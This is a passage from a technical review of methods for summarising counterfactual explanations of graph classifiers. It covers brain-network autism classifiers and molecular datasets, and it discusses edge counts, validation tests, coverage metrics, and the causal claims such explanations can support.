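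A test of individual edges would be stricter. In the earlier example, the search made 250 removals among 15 regions with 105 possible edges. If these removals were spread at random, about ten edges would get none, but each region would still have a total of about 33. The region heatmap would look perfect even though a tenth of the relevant edges were missing from the aggregate.

The rule is also close to the easiest possible test. The classifier's score is a weighted count of edges, so each edge's effect on the score is independent of the other edges, and counting edges one at a time loses very little information. Success on this rule therefore gives little reason to trust the heatmaps for Autoencoders or Graph2Vec.

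The same data would support a harder test. Lanciano and colleagues also describe a classifier that uses a single set S of seven regions and compares each child's edges inside S with the averages for the two groups. Let e(u, v) be 1 if the child has the edge and 0 otherwise, and let w_TD and w_ASD be the fractions of typically developing and autistic children who have it. The classifier's two numbers are

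x = Σ |e(u, v) − w_TD(u, v)| and y = Σ |e(u, v) − w_ASD(u, v)|,

where the sums run over all pairs in S. Because e is either 0 or 1, |e − w| equals w + (1 − 2w)e, and so

x − y = constant + 2 Σ (w_ASD(u, v) − w_TD(u, v))·e(u, v).

If the boundary is the diagonal x = y, which separates the groups well, each of the 21 possible edges has a known weight, positive for some edges and negative for others. One could then check whether the counts, corrected for opportunities, recover the sign of each weight and the order of their sizes. The classifier is realistic, with an average accuracy of 86% on children outside its training data.

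### A simulated disease in brain scans

Arudkar, Evans and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test on images in *Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers*. They trained a neural network to detect Parkinson's disease from structural brain scans, using a dataset of 3,841 images from 1,289 people, and it was 77.9% accurate on the test images. They then trained a second network, the generator, to change the classifier's label by smoothly stretching and shrinking parts of the brain in the scan. To produce a global explanation, they mapped these deformations onto a standard brain and averaged them separately for each direction of change.

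The method was tested on a simulated disease. The same people were randomly assigned to a disease group or a control group, and each image in the disease group was given one of two artificial features, either shrunken white matter in the cerebellum or a deformed right ventricle. A classifier trained on these images was 99.8% accurate. Since the assignment was random, the classifier must have relied almost entirely on the artificial features.

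The table shows how often the deformations flipped the label of a test image.

| Classifier and deformation | Healthy to disease | Disease to healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's, individual | 100% | 100% |
| Parkinson's, averaged | 100% | 95.4% |
| Simulated disease, individual | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated disease, averaged | 89.2% | 37.7% |

A plausible explanation for the fall to 37.7% is that one of the features is enough to make a healthy brain look diseased, but making a diseased brain look healthy requires repairing the feature that the particular person has. If half the people need one repair and half need the other, the average contains each repair at about half strength, which is often too little to change the classification.

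The average change from healthy to disease showed only one of the two planted features, while the average change from disease to healthy showed both. This supports Abrate and Bonchi's decision to count changes in both classes.

A high flip rate doesn't guarantee that the maps match the planted features. Arudkar and colleagues also trained a generator that could change the image's brightness freely. Its averages flipped 100% of the healthy images and 83.5% of the diseased ones, but the researchers judged that its maps resembled the planted features less closely. They compared them by eye, so this test also lacks an overlap statistic.

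They then divided the brain into five regions. For the Parkinson's classifier, keeping only the changes in the region that contains the midbrain still flipped 93.2% of healthy images and 99.2% of patients' images. But undoing the changes in that region alone prevented at most 4.2% of the flips, so changes elsewhere could usually substitute for them. With the simulated disease, the same region was both necessary and sufficient for over 99% of the images. This is correct, since both planted features were in that region, but it also means the test couldn't separate their effects.

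Arudkar and colleagues also cite brainstem shrinkage, a known sign of Parkinson's, as support. But they report that the brainstem expands when a healthy image becomes a Parkinson's one and contracts in the opposite case. Either the classifier associates the disease with a larger brainstem, or the reported direction is wrong. Checking only that the explanation highlights a region known from the literature would miss this.

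Much of the design would work for graphs. The standard brain, like node identity, lets one combine changes from different people. The regional test is easy to adapt by undoing all the edits in one division of the brain and querying the classifier again. Averaging has no exact equivalent, since an edge can't be half removed. If half the patients need one edge removed and half need another, the counters show how many times each edge was removed, but not that the removals came from different patients.

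### Applying the top changes to new graphs

The flip rates for averaged deformations suggest a similar test for edge counts. One would build the counters from half of the graphs and use them to rank the possible changes separately for each of the two predicted classes. For each graph in the other half, one would apply the changes in the order ranked for its predicted class, skipping any that the graph doesn't allow, and query the classifier after each edit to find how many edits are needed to flip the label.

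The earlier graph has 67 of the 105 possible edges in the autism-dense set and needs to lose five of them. If those 105 edges top the ranking, the first five removals are enough, and the edges to remove would be within about the first eight entries. Edges removed at random from all 667 would be in the set only a tenth of the time, so about 50 removals would be needed.

If the ranking does no better than random edits, it doesn't describe the classifier. If it does no better than a ranking by how much each edge differs between the diagnostic groups, the counterfactuals have added little to what the labelled data already showed. If it needs far more edits than a separate search for each graph, the classifier may be responding to different edges in different people, as with the simulated disease, in which case a single ranking is a poor summary. *COMRECGC* (2025) looks for changes that each work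 for several graphs, which would suit this case better.

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) shows that the outcome can depend on how an edge is removed. Its benchmark of graph neural networks covers nine datasets, with ten training runs for each combination of dataset, network type and depth. Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, so that each has a weight of 1/3. Deleting two of the edges raises the weight of the remaining message to 1, while keeping the edges but setting their messages to zero leaves it at 1/3.

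Di Mauro and colleagues built one edge ranking with each kind of removal, then scored both rankings on test graphs by how much the output changed when they removed the top edges. In nine of the 11 combinations of dataset and network where the two kinds of removal could differ, each ranking scored higher under the kind of removal used to build it.

A black-box classifier accepts only whole graphs, so its user can delete an edge but can't block a message inside the network. Abrate and Bonchi's search and the proposed test would both edit edges, which gives the edge counts an advantage. Passing the test would show that the counts predict the effect of adding and removing edges, but not that the classifier uses the information each edge carries, since deleting one edge can also change the weight of others.

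### Repeating the analysis

A stability test repeats the analysis and compares the rankings. What a disagreement means depends on what has changed between the repeats.

With the classifier and the graphs fixed, only the random choices in the search vary. If the rankings still disagree, the counts are too noisy, and more searches per graph should help. Other methods are often unstable in this way too. Di Mauro and colleagues ran GNNExplainer, which learns a weight for each edge, five times on each graph and often got weakly correlated rankings. In a separate pilot, 1,600 rounds of optimisation weren't enough to show that the rankings had settled.

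One could also keep the classifier fixed and resample people from the dataset with replacement before adding up the counts. If the ranking changes a lot between samples, a few people determine much of it. Even if their counterfactuals are accurate, the aggregate would not be a reliable guide to how the classifier handles anyone else.

Retraining the classifier on each new sample is a different test, because the rule itself may change. Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026) show in *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* how much can change even without new data. They trained two support vector machines on brain scans of 871 people, 403 of them autistic, using the same 116 regions as Abrate and Bonchi's autism data. The machines differed only in how they measured the distance between two people's correlation tables. Given a random autistic person and a random control,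 one machine gave the autistic person the higher score 71% of the time and the other 72%.

Amoroso and colleagues then suppressed each region in turn and recorded how much the classifier's score changed. The two rankings of regions had a correlation of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.77). Both rankings could be faithful, since they describe different classifiers. But a neuroscientist who had seen only one could not have known how much that ranking depended on the choice of distance.

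High agreement can also be misleading, as a test on repeated scans shows. In *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a model that predicts cognitive test scores from functional connectivity. For each person, they ranked seven brain networks by how much deleting all of a network's connections changed the prediction.

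Rankings from two halves of the same scan had an average correlation of about 0.95. For 74 people who were scanned again, typically about two years later, the correlation between their first and later scans was about 0.61. But it was still about 0.47 when Bhat and colleagues paired each person's first scan with someone else's later scans, so much of the apparent agreement came from a pattern that people shared.

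A global explanation is meant to find a shared pattern, so finding one isn't a problem in itself. However, the model explained less than 10% of the variation in scores, and the deletions overlapped because deleting either of two networks also removes the connections between them. The shared pattern may therefore be partly due to the deletion procedure. Edge counts could likewise be stable because the same edges are common in every sample.

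### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels helps to separate what the classifier has learned about the diagnosis from patterns that would appear anyway. One randomly reassigns the 49 autism labels among the 101 children, trains the same type of classifier, runs the same search and counts the edge changes. Repeating this 100 times shows the counts to expect when the labels carry no information about autism. For Autoencoders, with a median of 141 queries per graph, this would take roughly 1.4 million queries, plus the training.

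With 6,670 possible edges, some will get high counts by chance. Recording the highest count in each of the 100 shuffled runs gives a suitable threshold. If an edge's real count exceeds 95 of these highest counts, chance is an unlikely explanation. The same test should be applied to the corrected rates, because an edge that is common throughout the dataset has more opportunities for removal in every run.

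A real aggregate can be faithful even if it looks like the shuffled ones. With so few children, a classifier can learn accidental differences between randomly chosen groups, and a faithful aggregate will describe them. But these differences should vary from one shuffle to the next. If the classifiers assign very different labels while the heatmap barely changes, the heatmap probably reflects a property of the graphs or the search. For Autoencoders, this would test the suspicion that the bright frontal area is partly due to where the well-connected regions are.

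### Planting rules with interactions

Contrast Subgraphs can't show how the counts behave when edges interact, but a researcher can write a classifier that does. The search only needs a function that returns 0 or 1, so the researcher can choose a few edges, write a rule about them, and run the search on real brain graphs. The classifier needs no training, so its rule is known exactly.

Di Mauro and colleagues used one dataset whose rule could be adapted for this test. Its graphs may contain a house, a grid and a wheel, and are positive if they contain exactly two of these shapes. Di Mauro and colleagues measured changes in the networks' output, but not whether the explanations recovered the rule. An equivalent rule for brain graphs would return 1 if exactly two of the edges AB, AC and BC are present.

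Suppose the dataset contains each of the eight combinations of these edges once, and the search finds every nearest counterfactual. The counts for AB are then C₀⁺ = 4, C₀⁻ = 1, C₁⁺ = 1 and C₁⁻ = 2. All four are above zero, which correctly shows that the effect of AB depends on the other edges. If the actual search left two of these counts at zero, its aggregate would miss the interaction.

The result depends on how common the three edges are. If each occurs independently in 10% of the graphs, only about one graph in 1,000 has all three. A dataset of 101 children would probably contain none, so C₀⁻ would be zero and the rule would look much like "at least two". If each edge instead occurred independently in about half the graphs, each combination would appear in about 13 children.

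Such tests should also compare rules with each other. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proposes that two different classifiers should have different explanations for at least one input that they label the same. It warns that even combining many local explanations may not explain some classifiers informatively. The rules about edges p, q, r and s are an example for edge counts, because they pair the edges differently but gave identical counts. Testing both rules on real graphs would show whether adding pair counts is enough to distinguish them in practice.

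Most benchmarks plant a pattern in the data and train a classifier to detect it, much as Alfeo and colleagues did for BoCSoR and Arudkar and colleagues did with the simulated disease. The results are harder to interpret because the classifier may have learned something else. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) measures how well explanations rank the nodes of a planted pattern above the others, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. On two artificial tasks, GNNExplainer scored 0.94 and 0.72, while Integrated Gradients, which is based on the network's sensitivity to its inputs, scored 0.88 and 0.22. The last score is far below chance, either because Integrated Gradients may have misdescribed the network or because the network may have relied on something outside the pattern. Villia and colleagues measured the share of edits that touch a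 planted shape, which is ambiguous in the same way.

*GNNInterpreter* (2022) generates graphs that represent what a classifier has learned about each class. For some classes, these graphs didn't match the planted shape, which could have meant that either the explanation or the classifier was wrong. To find out which, the researchers built new graphs with misleading shapes suggested by the explanation. The classifier wrongly put a large proportion of them in the class being explained, so the explanation had accurately reflected the classifier's mistake.

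Tests with a known rule can also expose failures that other measures miss. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies graph neural networks that produce an explanation along with each label. It shows that many such networks can classify as well as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the labels, and that most faithfulness measures can fail to detect this.

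## Summaries that use larger structures or representative graphs

Edge counts have two limitations that reweighting cannot remove. A single edge may be too small to mean much, because one link among 6,670 rarely corresponds to anything neuroscientists have named. Graphs in datasets without node identity, such as collections of molecules, also have no common edges to count. Researchers have therefore tried changing structures larger than edges, and have summarised molecular datasets with whole graphs or with changes that work for many molecules.

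### Triangles and cliques

Abrate and colleagues argue that an explanation made of single edges may be "too fine-grained" to be interesting. Brain networks contain many triangles (two regions that both connect to a third are often connected to each other) and many dense groups of regions. Neuroscientists tend to describe disorders as too much or too little connectivity within and between areas. The 2023 search therefore repeatedly adds connections in a sparse part of the graph and removes them from a dense part until the label flips.

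The triangle version, TRI, gives each pair of regions the score

s(u, v) = T(u) + T(v),

where T(u) is the number of triangles that include region u. It ranks the existing edges and the missing edges separately by this score. At each step, it removes the next edge on one list and adds the next edge on the other. The stated aim is to open triangles in dense areas and close them in sparse ones. But the printed algorithm ranks existing edges from the lowest score up and missing edges from the highest score down. If the search starts at the top of each list, it will do the opposite.

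The other version, CLI, removes and adds cliques, which are groups of brain regions that all connect to each other. It picks a region in a dense area, finds a large clique around it that overlaps little with any it has already removed, and deletes all the clique's edges. It then fully connects groups of regions in sparse areas until it has added about as many edges as it removed. A clique of ten regions has 45 edges, so one step can change dozens of edges. A variant called RCLI first ranks the lobes by density, so that the changes fall in fewer lobes.

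TRI adds one edge for every edge it removes, so the number of edges never changes. When the threshold is a percentile of each person's correlations, TRI's counterfactuals have as many edges as real graphs do. This is an advantage over the 2021 search, which doesn't ensure matching edge counts, though Abrate and colleagues don't stress it.

Abrate and colleagues tested the methods on seven brain datasets with 79 to 123 graphs each. The table shows the percentage of graphs for which each search found a counterfactual, with class 0 before the slash and class 1 after it.

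| Dataset | Classifier accuracy | Single edges | TRI | CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 92% | 100 / 85 | 100 / 100 | 91 / 100 |
| Bipolar disorder | 66% | 70 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| ADHD | 80% | 75 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Cannabis use | 93% | 74 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 56 / 100 |
| ADHD (OHSU) | 68% | 100 / 87 | 62 / 58 | 53 / 87 |
| Hyperactivity (PEK) | 71% | 100 / 91 | 89 / 96 | 100 / 91 |
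| Sex (KKI) | 66% | 90 / 100 | 90 / 71 | 90 / 100 |

TRI did best on the first four datasets, where a graph has about 667 edges among 116 regions. The last three have 190 regions but only 48 to 199 edges per graph, which leaves few triangles to open. If someone aggregated the changes, these failures would leave graphs out of the counts, including 44% of the class-0 graphs with CLI on the cannabis data.

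TRI's counterfactuals were about as far from the original graphs as those of the single-edge search, while CLI's and RCLI's were further. The closest counterfactuals came from a baseline that starts with the nearest real graph in the other class and undoes as many differences as it can.

The larger units make an explanation easier to put into words, but the brain regions in it can depend on the method. For one autism patient, CLI removed connections only in the frontal lobe and added them mostly in the posterior fossa, which contains the cerebellum. For the same patient and classifier, TRI removed connections mainly in the occipital lobe and added them mainly in the insula and cingulate gyri.

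The classifier makes this kind of disagreement likely. It describes each graph by the smallest positive eigenvalues of its normalised Laplacian and assigns a label by comparing them with those of other graphs. Like Graph2Vec, it ignores the identity of each brain region, so it can't detect that a change is in the frontal lobe. An explanation that names the frontal lobe only describes the location of one set of edits that changed the label.

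All of these are local explanations, and turning them into edge counts is risky because CLI adds and removes whole cliques without checking that each edge matters. Abrate and colleagues tried undoing RCLI's edits afterwards and found that the counterfactuals hardly changed. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it looks more like a sign of fragility. A backward search keeps every reversal that leaves the label flipped, so if it keeps few, the label probably reverts easily. That would suggest that most of the edits were necessary, which would make counting them less risky.

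### A few graphs that stand for many

*Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Kosan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a summary for molecules that doesn't require matching nodes across graphs. The method, GCFExplainer, takes all the graphs that a classifier puts in an undesired class, such as "mutagenic" (liable to damage DNA), and looks for a small set of graphs in the desired class that together are close to as many of the undesired graphs as possible.

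An edit here can add or remove an edge or a node, or change a node's label, such as its type of atom. GED(G, H) is the smallest number of edits that turns G into H, and the method divides it by the sizes of the two graphs:

d(G, H) = GED(G, H) / (|V_G| + |V_H| + |E_G| + |E_H|).

A graph H in the desired class covers an input graph G if the distance d(G, H) is at most a threshold θ. The coverage of a set of graphs is the share of inputs that at least one of them covers. The cost of the set is the typical distance, such as the median, from an input to the nearest graph in the set. The task is to find the set of k graphs with the highest coverage. The average molecule in the Mutagenicity dataset has about 30 atoms and 31 bonds, so θ = 0.1 allows about 12 edits. In the AIDS dataset, where molecules are half that size, it allows about 6.

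Huang and colleagues prove that this task is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can always solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP. They start from maximum coverage, a problem already known to be NP-hard. It supplies a collection of sets and asks for the k sets that together contain the most items. The proof disguises this as a problem about graphs:

- Each item becomes an input graph shaped like a star, with the item's name on one of the outer nodes.
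- Each set becomes a star with a special mark at its centre and the names of all its items on the outer nodes. The classifier accepts only these marked stars.
- One edit can add any group of labels or delete any group, but not both.

Turning an item's star into a set's star takes one edit if the item belongs to the set, because we only need to add labels. Otherwise, we need a second edit to delete the item's name. When θ allows one edit, each set's star therefore covers exactly the items in that set, so the best k graphs give the best k sets. Any fast, exact algorithm for the graph problem would also solve maximum coverage.

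GCFExplainer settles for an approximate answer. It treats all possible graphs as points on a map, with a path between any two that differ by one edit, and explores the map with a random walk. The probability of stepping from a graph to its neighbour v is proportional to I(v)·N(v). N(v) reflects how often the walk has already visited v, and

I(v) = p(v)·(α·coverage({v}) + (1 − α)·gain(v)).

Here p(v) is the classifier's probability that v belongs to the desired class, gain(v) is the coverage that v would add to the current candidates, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that balances the two kinds of coverage. Only visits to graphs in the desired class increase N(v). Each such visit makes the walk more likely to return to that graph, so the walk settles on a few graphs in each neighbourhood. At each step it also has a 10% chance of jumping back to an input graph, usually one that few candidates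 cover. After 50,000 steps, the most visited graphs become the final candidates.

Kosan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *GCFExplainer*, an extended version of the work, state that the method needs only the classifier's predictions. However, those predictions must be probabilities. If the classifier returned only labels, like the black box Abrate and Bonchi assume, p(v) would be zero for every graph in the undesired class. A walk surrounded by such graphs would have nothing to guide it, so the formula would need changing.

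The last step greedily picks the candidate that covers the most inputs, then the one that covers the most of those remaining, and so on. Suppose candidate A covers inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, candidate B covers 1, 2 and 5, and candidate C covers 3, 4 and 6. With a budget of two, greedy selection picks A and then B or C, covering five inputs, although B and C together would cover all six. Greedy selection always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage, because adding a graph to a set never covers more new inputs than adding it to a subset of that set. This guarantee applies only to choosing among the candidates, so greedy selection can't recover the most useful graphs if the walk missed them.

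Huang and colleagues compared GCFExplainer with three baselines, which applied the same greedy selection to real graphs from the desired class or to the output of two local methods. The table gives the results for ten graphs and θ = 0.1.

| Dataset | Coverage, GCFExplainer | Coverage, best baseline | Median distance, GCFExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 (anticancer activity) | 27.85% | 17.61% | 0.128 |
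| Mutagenicity | 37.08% | 31.99% | 0.114 |
| AIDS (activity against HIV) | 14.66% | 8.96% | 0.152 |
| Proteins (enzyme or not) | 10.93% | 8.74% | 0.186 |

GCFExplainer is clearly better than the baselines, but its ten graphs leave between 63% and 89% of the inputs uncovered, so they reveal little about how the classifier treats most of the dataset. Using more graphs raises coverage but makes the summary longer. Kosan and colleagues got better results on three of the four datasets by first grouping similar inputs and then running a separate walk for each group.

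An example from the AIDS data shows why summarising local counterfactuals is difficult. Huang and colleagues took four similar molecules classified as inactive against HIV. Two local methods flipped each label by removing two bonds, but in different places in each molecule. Each of these counterfactuals was more than five edits from the other molecules, so none could represent the group. GCFExplainer found one graph within four edits of all four molecules. From this graph, Huang and colleagues inferred that changing ketones and ethers into aldehydes makes the classifier predict activity, and they note that aldehydes can inhibit an enzyme HIV needs.

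The shared explanation takes up to four edits per molecule where two would have been enough. GCFExplainer also doesn't output the rule itself. Huang and colleagues worked it out by comparing the inputs with the representative graph, and someone who knew less chemistry might have found a different rule, or none.

### Changes that several graphs share

Two later methods report the change itself. *COMRECGC*, by Fournier and Medya, groups counterfactuals by what had to change. A neural network first maps each graph to a point in a 64-dimensional space, so that the distance between two points approximates the edit distance between the graphs. The change from an input G to its counterfactual H is the vector z(H) − z(G), where z(G) and z(H) are their positions in this space. Two changes count as the same if some vector lies within a distance Δ of both, and Fournier and Medya set Δ to 0.02.

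The search uses a random walk with several heads that start from different inputs. At each step, one head, the leader, moves towards the desired class, and each of the others makes the edit that brings its overall change closest to the leader's. This makes it more likely that one change will work for several graphs. A clustering algorithm then groups similar vectors, and a greedy step selects the groups that cover the most inputs.

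With ten explanations, *COMRECGC* covered 39.4% of the inputs on Mutagenicity, compared with 37.1% for GCFExplainer. It covered 15.2% on AIDS, compared with 14.7%, and 26.1% on NCI1, compared with 27.9%, so neither method has a clear lead on the molecular datasets. On Proteins, *COMRECGC* covered 18.0% and GCFExplainer 10.9%. But Fournier and Medya say they used θ = 0.15 on that dataset, and their figure for GCFExplainer matches the one Huang and colleagues obtained with θ = 0.1. The looser threshold may account for some of the gap on Proteins.

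Coverage also depends on how similar two changes must be to count as the same. In an experiment on Mutagenicity with 100 explanations, doubling the threshold Δ from 0.02 to 0.04 raised coverage from 51.8% to 90.0%. Coverage rose because less similar changes were grouped together, not because the classifier behaved more uniformly.

Some of the groups are easy to interpret. One removes an NO₂ group, which turns mutagenic molecules into ones that the classifier labels safe. Another, which removes two hydrogen atoms and a carbon atom, is harder to interpret. Fournier and Medya acknowledge that their search doesn't check whether a changed molecule could exist.

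*Global Graph Counterfactual Explanation* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces GlobalGCE, a method that produces explicit rules, each naming a piece of a graph and a replacement for it. The method starts with pieces of 3 to 20 nodes that occur in many of the inputs. An autoencoder learns to propose a replacement for each piece that moves graphs into the desired class without changing more than necessary. A greedy step then picks the 10 to 30 rules that together work for the most graphs. The method can apply up to two rules to the same graph.

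He et al. tested GlobalGCE on 1,000 artificial graphs, half with no cycles and half with at least one rectangle. The intended rule was to join the two ends of a four-node line, which makes a rectangle. GlobalGCE found this rule but also added both diagonals, which He et al. call minor noise. But the diagonals might accurately describe the classifier's behavior. Since half the graphs have no cycles, a classifier can separate the two groups by looking for any cycle, including the triangles that the diagonals create.

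A rule can also work for many graphs without showing what mattered about the originals. On Mutagenicity, GlobalGCE considered only pieces that occur in more than 92.59% of the inputs. Pieces this common are unlikely to explain why these molecules were in their class. In one example rule, the replacement contains bromine and a triple bond, and He and colleagues note that bromine can form products that react with DNA. The rule may therefore show that the classifier associates bromine with mutagens, but it doesn't show that the replaced piece had kept the molecule in its original class.

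He and colleagues also propose a measure of how scattered the edits are. If the changed edges form c separate connected patches on average, the score is

1 / (c − 0.9).

One patch scores 10, and two patches score 0.91. On Mutagenicity, GlobalGCE scored 1.11, equivalent to an average of about 1.8 patches, while GCFExplainer scored 0.05, equivalent to about 21. The measure reflects a real difference in readability, since one compact change is easier to describe than twenty scattered ones. It also inherently favours GlobalGCE, which replaces only one or two connected pieces.

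### Edits learned during training, and why coverage figures don't compare

*Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, He and Li, 2026) presents GCSGNN, which learns its explanations along with the classifier. The network turns each graph into a list of numbers, its embedding. A shared edit sets the numbers at a few positions in this list to fixed values. For example, an edit that sets the second number to 0.9 and the fourth to −0.3 would turn (0.2, 0.7, −0.1, 0.4) into (0.2, 0.9, −0.1, −0.3). A decoder converts the result back into a graph. Training rewards correct labels, accurate reconstruction and edits that move graphs into the desired class.

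In one test, the graphs were images of handwritten digits, with pixels as nodes, and the edits had to turn a 0 into a 1. One edit added a vertical stroke to wide zeros and weakened the surrounding loop. Another removed nearly the whole loop from already narrow zeros. GNNExplainer, which Zheng and colleagues adapted to produce counterfactuals, flipped the labels with scattered pixels that looked nothing like a 1. Its coverage was still 98.49%, slightly higher than GCSGNN's 97.80%, so high coverage doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation.

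On molecules, GCSGNN's coverage was 80.28% for AIDS, 93.72% for BZR_MD and 99.84% for MUTAG (a different dataset from Mutagenicity). GlobalGCE's was 93.34% for AIDS, 93.07% for NCI1 and 97.68% for Mutagenicity. These figures are not comparable with GCFExplainer's 14.66% on AIDS. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor He and colleagues set a limit on distance, so a counterfactual counts however much the graph has changed.

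Without such a limit, high coverage can be trivial, because a single graph in the desired class would be a valid counterfactual for every input. A decoder that always produced that graph would therefore achieve full coverage. In the same experiment, GCSGNN's changes on AIDS were about twice as large as GCFExplainer's, with average distances of 16.31 and 8.10 on Zheng and colleagues' scale.

The classifiers differ too. GCSGNN trains its classifier both to perform its task and to be easy to flip with a few shared edits, so some of the coverage comes from that training. When Zheng and colleagues trained the explanation parts after the classifier, coverage fell sharply. They also used a trained GCSGNN as the classifier for most of the rival methods to explain. He and colleagues trained their own classifiers and ran GCFExplainer for 1,000 steps, although Huang and colleagues had found that it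 needed 50,000 to converge fully on Mutagenicity. As a result, GCFExplainer's coverage on the AIDS data is 14.66% in one paper, 0.34% in another and 2.82% in the third.

GCSGNN also can't audit a classifier that someone else has already trained, which the edge counters can do. It builds a new classifier with explanations included.

### What each summary tells a reader

| Method | What the reader gets | What the reader must work out |
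|---|---|---|
| Edge counters | How often each edge was added or removed, for both classes | Which edges change together |
| GCFExplainer | A few whole graphs in the desired class | What changed, and which part of the change mattered |
| *COMRECGC* | Groups of similar changes, with example graphs | What the changes in a group have in common |
| GlobalGCE | Pieces to replace and their replacements | Whether the removal or the insertion mattered |
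| GCSGNN | Shared edits to the embedding, with decoded examples | What each edit means in terms of the graph |

Huang and colleagues call GCFExplainer "the first global counterfactual explainer for graph classification" and describe Abrate and Bonchi's method as local. Whether that is right depends on the meaning of "global". The 2021 edge aggregate already described a classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset, and it did so using counterfactuals. But each of its counterfactuals came from a separate search for one graph, and the summary came afterwards. GCFExplainer searches for counterfactuals that serve many graphs at once, and it limits how many a reader has to look at. It is the first in that narrower sense. (Huang and colleagues also say that Abrate and Bonchi's search only removes edges, which is wrong, and their own discussion of related work contradicts it.)

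Another difference is that the edge counters cover changes in both directions between class 0 and class 1, while GCFExplainer and the three methods that followed it normally explain only how to get from the undesired class to the desired one. This suits a chemist who wants to make a molecule safer, but it is a serious omission in a description of the classifier. If removing an NO₂ group makes mutagens look safe to the classifier, adding one to a safe molecule might make it look mutagenic, or the classifier might require something else as well. A one-directional summary can't distinguish these possibilities.

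The choice of desired class can also be arbitrary. Huang and colleagues treat mutagenic molecules as undesired, while the example rules from He and colleagues turn non-mutagens into mutagens. Zheng and colleagues label the larger class undesired in their molecular datasets. A researcher could run any of these methods again with the classes swapped and, for the methods that report changes, check the two runs against each other. If a change v often moves graphs from class 0 to class 1, the opposite change, −v, should often appear among the changes from class 1 to class 0. The edge counters allow the same comparison between additions in one class and removals in the other.

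Representative graphs would probably work badly for brain networks. With 116 regions and about 667 edges per graph, θ = 0.1 allows about 156 edits. One graph could cover two children only if their own graphs were at most about 312 edits apart. In the autism data, the nearest suitable real graph from the other class is about 1,000 edits away. Unless graphs within a class are much closer together than that, each representative graph would cover one child, and ten would cover about a fifth of a class. The search could also require over 300 million queries, since it would check 6,670 neighbours at each of 50,000 steps.

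Grouping the changes is more promising, and it is simpler here because the brain graphs all have the same nodes. Each change is a vector with 6,670 entries: 1 for each edge added, −1 for each edge removed and 0 for the rest. The vectors can be clustered directly, without a neural network to embed the graphs first. The edge counters add up the positive and negative entries separately for each class, which loses information about whether two common removals occur in the same patients or in two different kinds of patient. Clustering the vectors before adding them up would preserve that information. The random search might pick different edges for similar patients, so it would be best to run it many times for each person and cluster each person's average vector.

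## Three causal claims that an edge count can be taken to make

Edge counts, representative graphs and shared edits all describe how a classifier's output depends on its input. Neuroscientists mostly want to know about the brain, and a high count for an edge can suggest any of three causal claims:

1. Changing this edge in the input changes the classifier's output.
2. This connection differs between patients and controls because of the condition.
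3. Changing this connection in a person would change the condition.

Some of these claims can easily be true while others are false. A classifier that guesses from photographs whether people are over 60 will probably respond to grey hair. Editing the hair colour in a photograph can flip the label, so claim 1 is true. Ageing turns hair grey, so claim 2 is true as well. But claim 3 is false, because dyeing someone's hair doesn't make them younger.

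Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, similarly separates what caused a model's output from how the features affect each other in the world, and from what a person can change.

### What the counterfactuals establish about the classifier

For claim 1, the search runs real experiments, because it changes the classifier's input and observes the new output. Anyone can submit the same graph to a classifier with and without an edge. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so researchers compare group averages instead.

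Let G+e be the graph G with edge e present, and G−e the same graph with e absent. The effect of e alone on the label is

τ_e(G) = f(G+e) − f(G−e),

which is 1 if the edge moves the graph into class 1, −1 if it moves the graph into class 0, and 0 if it makes no difference. One of the two graphs is G itself, so measuring the effect takes one new query.

A counterfactual usually measures the joint effect of several edits. For example, the label of patient USM_0050453 flips from autism to typically developing after one edge is removed and another is added. If that search finished, it undid each edit separately, leaving only the other in place, and the autism label came back both times. In that case neither edit alone flips the label, but both edges are still counted.

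The same two queries show that each edge has its own effect on the counterfactual graph. So if a finished search changed an edge, claim 1 is true of at least one graph, though possibly not of any graph in the dataset.

The average effect of e over a dataset of N graphs is

(1/N) Σ τ_e(G).

This has the same form as the average treatment effect in a medical trial, with the classifier's label as the outcome, but one can calculate it exactly for the dataset. The average effect can be tiny even for an edge that the classifier uses. Under the rule that puts a child in the autism class for having more than 62 of the 105 possible edges among 15 regions, a given edge changes the label only if the child has exactly 62 of the other 104. If four of the 101 children do, the edge's average effect is 0.04.

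Positive and negative effects can also cancel, as they would under the earlier rule that requires exactly one of AB and AC, so they are worth reporting separately.

One can detect edges that matter only in combination by making a random set of other edits to the graph, then querying the classifier on the result with and without edge e.

| Question | Experiment | Queries for the autism data |
|---|---|---|
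| Does e alone flip this graph's label? | Change e in the original graph | 1 |
| Do these edits together flip it? | Make all the edits at once | 1 |
| How often does e alone flip a label? | Change e in every graph | 101 per edge, or 673,670 for all edges |
| How often does e matter after other edits? | Make 100 random sets of edits per graph, each with and without e | 20,200 per edge |

An edge count measures none of these effects directly, and an edge with a low count may still matter to the classifier. Baron imagines a bank that defines distance so that a change to an applicant's race always counts as larger than any other change. The nearest counterfactuals would then leave race out even if it affected the decision. He concludes that counterfactual explanations always provide some genuine information about what caused a model's output, but aren't guaranteed to provide all of it.

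In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a neural network on real data to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They looked for the smallest changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. In their final examples, the changes include race for the black students but not for the white students. Someone who saw only the white students' counterfactuals might conclude that the network ignored race.

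### Different meanings of "counterfactual"

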